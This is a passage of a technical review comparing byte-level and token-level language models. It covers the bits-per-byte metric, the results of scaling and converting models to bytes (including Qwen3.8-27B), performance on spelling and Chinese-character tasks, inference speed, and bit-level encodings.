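*Breaking the Token Ceiling* compares a byte model and a token model, each with about a billion parameters and trained to imitate a larger model. The byte model has fewer parameters and uses the same data, but takes 31% more computation. It is on course to overtake the token model as training continues.

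### Bits per byte is not a neutral score

Papers on byte models often report how well a model predicts text rather than how well it answers questions. They can't use the average loss per token for this, because a token covers more text than a byte. Instead, they divide the total cost of a text in bits by its length in bytes. For a text of B bytes split into N tokens, this gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

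Bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the average number of bits per token. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), for example, treats 1,732 tokens as equivalent to 8,192 bytes. If the token model averages 4 bits per token, it averages 4 × 1,732 / 8,192, or about 0.85, bits per byte. The paper describes this comparison as "vocabulary-agnostic".

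Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that it isn't. They consider models that have learned nothing and give all V entries in their vocabulary the same probability, so each token takes log₂ V bits to encode. The table shows the results for BPE tokenizers on English web text.

| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
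| 256 single bytes | 8.00 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 tokens | 14.56 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 20.00 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

A larger vocabulary makes each token harder to predict but reduces the number of tokens, and these effects don't cancel out. The untrained token models score far better than the untrained byte model because BPE has already found the common strings in English. A random choice from its vocabulary is much more likely to produce *the* than three random bytes are. The tokenizer therefore gives the model some knowledge of English before the network has learned anything.

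No other score can avoid the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score can't have all three of these properties:

- For a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split it.
- All untrained models get the same score.

This is because untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. A score with the first two properties depends only on the predictions and distinguishes better predictions from worse ones, so it can't also give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third.

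Bits per byte is therefore a fair measure of how well a complete system compresses text, but it doesn't isolate what the network has learned. It also predicts other abilities poorly. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and test scores ranged from 0.02 on grammar to −0.30 on mathematics. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

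### Plain bytes at larger scale

In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues returned to plain byte sequences without patches. They trained byte and token models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters and added two techniques to the byte models. During the first 30% of training, the network receives the average of four neighbouring embeddings and predicts the next four bytes but not their order, so it processes more text. The input vector for each byte also includes learned vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes, which gives the network information about common strings before its first layer.

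At equal numbers of parameters, the byte models needed fewer bits per byte. At equal training computation, the token models always did better. The first result also depends on the two techniques, which the standard token models didn't have. The fits that Wang and colleagues publish make it possible to separate the effects. For models of about 200 million parameters, each trained for the length that makes best use of its computation, they imply these values:

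| Input | Without either technique | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 1.12 bits per byte | 1.07 bits per byte |
| Tokens | 1.13 bits per byte | 1.10 bits per byte |

The two kinds of model perform almost equally well without the techniques. The byte model performs better with them, but the same fits imply that it uses about five times as much training computation as the token model.

Another experiment supports the idea that much of the byte models' advantage comes from the extra computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the token models' layers four times in a row, without lengthening the sequence, the token models closed most of the gap in bits per byte and answered questions better than the byte models.

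The results for letters are different. CUTE is a benchmark that tests how well models spell words and edit letters or words. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on similar exercises, then tested them on CUTE. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter models. The random strings are combinations such as *bdj*.

| Task | Tokens, real words | Tokens, random strings | Bytes, real words |
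|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Insert a letter | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Replace a letter | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Swap two letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% |

The token model could carry out these operations, since it usually got them right on random strings, but it usually failed on real words. Real words often arrive as one token, while a tokenizer has few long tokens for random strings, so it leaves most of their letters separate or in short groups. The random strings may also have been shorter and so easier, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the model failed on real words mainly because tokens hid their letters.

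### Byte models form their own segments

Although these byte models have no patches, Wang and colleagues found signs that they group letters internally. They gave a billion-parameter model strings such as "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily" to copy. While the model copied several letters in a row, attention in the middle layers kept returning to the same few positions near the ends of words, rather than simply moving through the original one letter at a time. These positions seem to collect information about the letters before them, even without spaces to mark the boundaries.

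The researchers then tested whether some layers could work with groups of bytes instead of single bytes. They divided each prompt into spans averaging about four bytes, with boundaries at bytes that were hard for a smaller model to predict. In a chosen range of layers, they replaced the vectors in each span with their average and passed the resulting change back to the individual bytes. Without retraining, the model's performance stayed close to normal when they did this in layers 21 to 27 of 28, a quarter of the network. Performance fell more when they did it in earlier layers.

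This is good evidence that the later layers don't need a separate calculation for each byte of the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has discarded the letters, because the original byte vectors bypass the averaged layers and remain available afterwards. The same treatment badly damaged a token model, but that comparison isn't very informative because the researchers also averaged about four tokens at a time, and four tokens often cover several words.

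The grouping fits the evidence that token models rebuild words when they receive single characters. It also affects how fast a byte model could run. The model's loss was below 0.1 bits on 56.6% of the bytes in the test text and above 4 bits on 7.4%. A small draft model can often predict the easy bytes, which the large model then checks together. In a simulation with a 200-million-parameter draft model, the large byte model accepted 9.5 bytes per pass, the same amount of text as a token model with a similar draft model.

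### Qwen3.8-27B with a 384-entry vocabulary

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported converting a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, to plain bytes. Its vocabulary already contained an entry for each of the 256 byte values, so they deleted the merged tokens and kept those entries, along with 35 special symbols and 93 unused places. The embedding table shrank from 1.27 billion numbers to about 2 million. They didn't change the design of the 64 main layers or add an encoder.

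The model could hardly read in this form, because almost all Chinese characters and most English words had previously arrived as larger tokens. On English, it needed 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original. Zhang and colleagues retrained all its weights in two stages:

1. The model studied entries for 12,126 Chinese characters and a large dictionary of words, mixed with general conversations. The original Qwen wrote the answers that it learned from, because in pilot experiments training on other people's text had reduced accuracy.
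2. It then read Wikipedia articles, along with more dictionary entries and conversations.

The model trained on a total of 4.77 gigabytes of text over 179 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Its English recovered within the first 100 steps, but its Chinese took the whole training run to recover. After the first stage, the model couldn't give the Chinese name for any of 12 English technical terms, although it got 11 of the 12 right when it was asked in English and had to answer in Chinese. It learned to translate all 12 during the second stage.

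The table compares the two versions with and without written reasoning. The byte version had no separate post-training.

| Test | Original, no reasoning | Bytes, no reasoning | Original, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 92.7% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
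| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| English characters and words (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' Chinese character tests | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The converted model kept most of its general abilities but did clearly worse on Chinese exams. Without reasoning, the byte version was also worse at following instructions than the original, possibly because it lacked the original's post-training.

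On CUTE, both versions spelled every word correctly without reasoning, so the gain came from other tasks. Accuracy at replacing letters rose from 37.2% to 71.2%, and at inserting them from 21.2% to 44.2%. Swapping letters improved only from 11.0% to 22.5%. Separate letters in the input evidently don't guarantee that a model can rearrange them, even when it writes its answer one letter at a time. The much smaller byte models in *Byte Language Models* did so almost perfectly, but only after practising such tasks.

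Gains were larger for some Chinese tasks. In one test, accuracy at swapping characters rose from 48.5% to 91.5%. Some of this gain may come from the dictionary training, though, which the original model didn't receive. Comparison with a token model trained on the same dictionaries would show how much the byte input contributed.

### What reasoning added and what it couldn't recover

With reasoning, the original Qwen nearly caught up with the byte version on CUTE, which supports the earlier evidence that token models can work around letters hidden by tokens by writing them out. The byte version still did better on several editing tasks. It inserted English letters correctly 95% of the time, versus 85% for the original, and reversed Chinese strings correctly 93% of the time, versus 59%.

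The CUTE averages with reasoning partly reflect whether the models finished their answers within the length limit. When asked to delete a word, the byte version reached the limit in 43 of its 100 answers and the original in 36. Without reasoning, both models were right more than 96% of the time on this task. On another task, which asks for a word with a similar spelling, the byte version reached the limit 53 times and scored 48%, while the original scored 67%.

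Some knowledge of Chinese characters disappeared in the conversion. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds:

| Question about a Chinese character | Original, no reasoning | Bytes, no reasoning | Original, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which other character sounds the same? | 96.5% | 57.5% | 99% | 88% |
| How is it pronounced? | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99% | 88% |
| How many strokes does it have? | 63.0% | 47.0% | 69% | 34% |
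| What is its main component? | 71.5% | 76.5% | 72% | 64% |

The original model usually had one token for each common character and could store facts about the character's sound and strokes in that token's embedding. The byte version first has to recognize the character from three bytes, which don't directly encode its sound or strokes. Token models have a similar problem with spelling, because they have to learn which letters make up each token. Reasoning helped the byte version compare sounds, but it doesn't reliably recover facts the model has lost.

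The model could still write the characters. When Zhang and colleagues had it copy all 12,126 of them twice, it made one mistake, while the original model made three. It could also copy a sentence in each of 22 languages, but without reasoning it produced acceptable translations and answers in only 11 of them, compared with 21 for the original. The extra training had covered only Chinese and English.

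### Speed and new kinds of error

Both versions of Qwen take about the same time for each forward pass, but the byte version produces one byte per pass instead of a whole token. On the same graphics processor, it therefore writes a little less than a quarter as fast, at 7.7 Chinese characters per second instead of 33.1, and 24.3 English characters per second instead of 115.4. It also takes 29.6 seconds to start answering a prompt of 65,536 bytes, compared with 4.5 seconds for the original, partly because its software is less finely tuned.

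Adding a small network that predicts several bytes ahead made the byte version about 3.3 times faster on other hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would bring it back to 70% to 80% of the original's speed when writing Chinese for a single user, though the original could also use a similar network.

Writing one byte at a time can also cause errors. The model sometimes wrote the correct first byte of a symbol but followed it with a wrong, valid continuation, which turned a multiplication sign into a geometric shape. A program that blocks invalid sequences doesn't catch such mistakes.

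Repetition was harder to control. In the byte version, 46% of answers repeated a sequence of eight units, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models. The usual remedy, lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared, fails with bytes because nearly every common byte appears within a few words. Further training reduced the repetition but at first made the model worse at mathematics.

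### Files that are not text

A byte model can also take images, sound or programs as input, since computers store all of them as bytes. ByteFormer, which researchers at Apple published in 2023, classifies files without first decoding them. It correctly identified the object in 77.3% of ImageNet photographs stored as TIFF files, compared with 72.2% for a comparable model that received pixels. It also recognized short spoken commands in WAV files with 95.4% accuracy.

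Another model, bGPT, generates files as well as reading them. In 2024, its developers trained it to convert music from a text format called ABC into MIDI, a format for electronic instruments. It predicted the MIDI files with an error of only 0.0011 bits per byte. It also learned to imitate a simple processor, using a program's machine instructions and the processor's starting state to predict the states that followed with more than 99.99% accuracy.

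The processor task is closer to computing on bits than any of the text benchmarks, because its instructions include logical operations. But a model could get the right results without representing individual bits. There are 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, so a large network could learn the result of an operation for each pair. Researchers could test for this by leaving some pairs out of training and checking whether the model still gets them right.

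### A byte is still one symbol

In a plain byte model, each byte normally just selects one of 256 rows in the embedding table, so the model doesn't receive the individual bits. The letter r is 01110010 in binary and capital R is 01010010, so they differ in only one bit, but their rows start out unrelated. The model has to learn from text that the two letters are related, just as a token model has to learn which tokens are related.

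The missing information would fit in a table of 256 × 8, or 2,048, entries, one for each bit of every possible byte. A table of the letters in every token would be far larger. Ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn the table of bits, apart from regularities such as capital letters and the UTF-8 rules for which bytes can follow each other. Typed bits are easier because each 0 or 1 is a separate byte with its own position, but a byte model has no advantage there over a model whose tokenizer already separates digits, as Nemotron's does.

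*Bit-level BPE* (2025) makes use of the fact that a network doesn't need its symbols to have eight bits. Many neighbouring Chinese characters share the first six bits of their UTF-8 codes, so the method writes those bits once and divides the rest of each character into two nine-bit symbols. For 生, whose three bytes are 11100111 10010100 10011111, this gives

$$111001 \;\mid\; 111001010 \;\mid\; 010011111$$

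If a character shares its first six bits with the previous one, it needs only two symbols instead of three. This shortens the sequence, but the network still looks up each nine-bit symbol in a table, so the symbol's bits are just as hidden.

An exception is DeepMem, a model with 100 million parameters that Khadangi (2026) describes in *Going Deeper With Memories*. Alongside a learned embedding, it gives each byte x a fixed code with one number for each bit:

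$$k_r = 2\left(\left\lfloor \frac{x}{2^r} \right\rfloor \bmod 2\right) - 1, \qquad r = 0, \dots, 7$$

The code represents each 1 bit as 1 and each 0 bit as −1. For the letter r, starting from the last bit, the code is −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1. BitTokens encode whole numbers in much the same way. DeepMem's main layers work on progressively shorter sequences, from 2,048 positions down to 16, and the code preserves the exact bytes throughout.

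DeepMem needed 1.013 bits per byte on educational web text, compared with 1.046 for a plain byte transformer of the same size. The two models differ in much more than this code, so the improvement doesn't show that access to the bits helped. Khadangi evaluated DeepMem on predicting text, answering multiple-choice questions and coping with typos, which call for little computation on the input bits.
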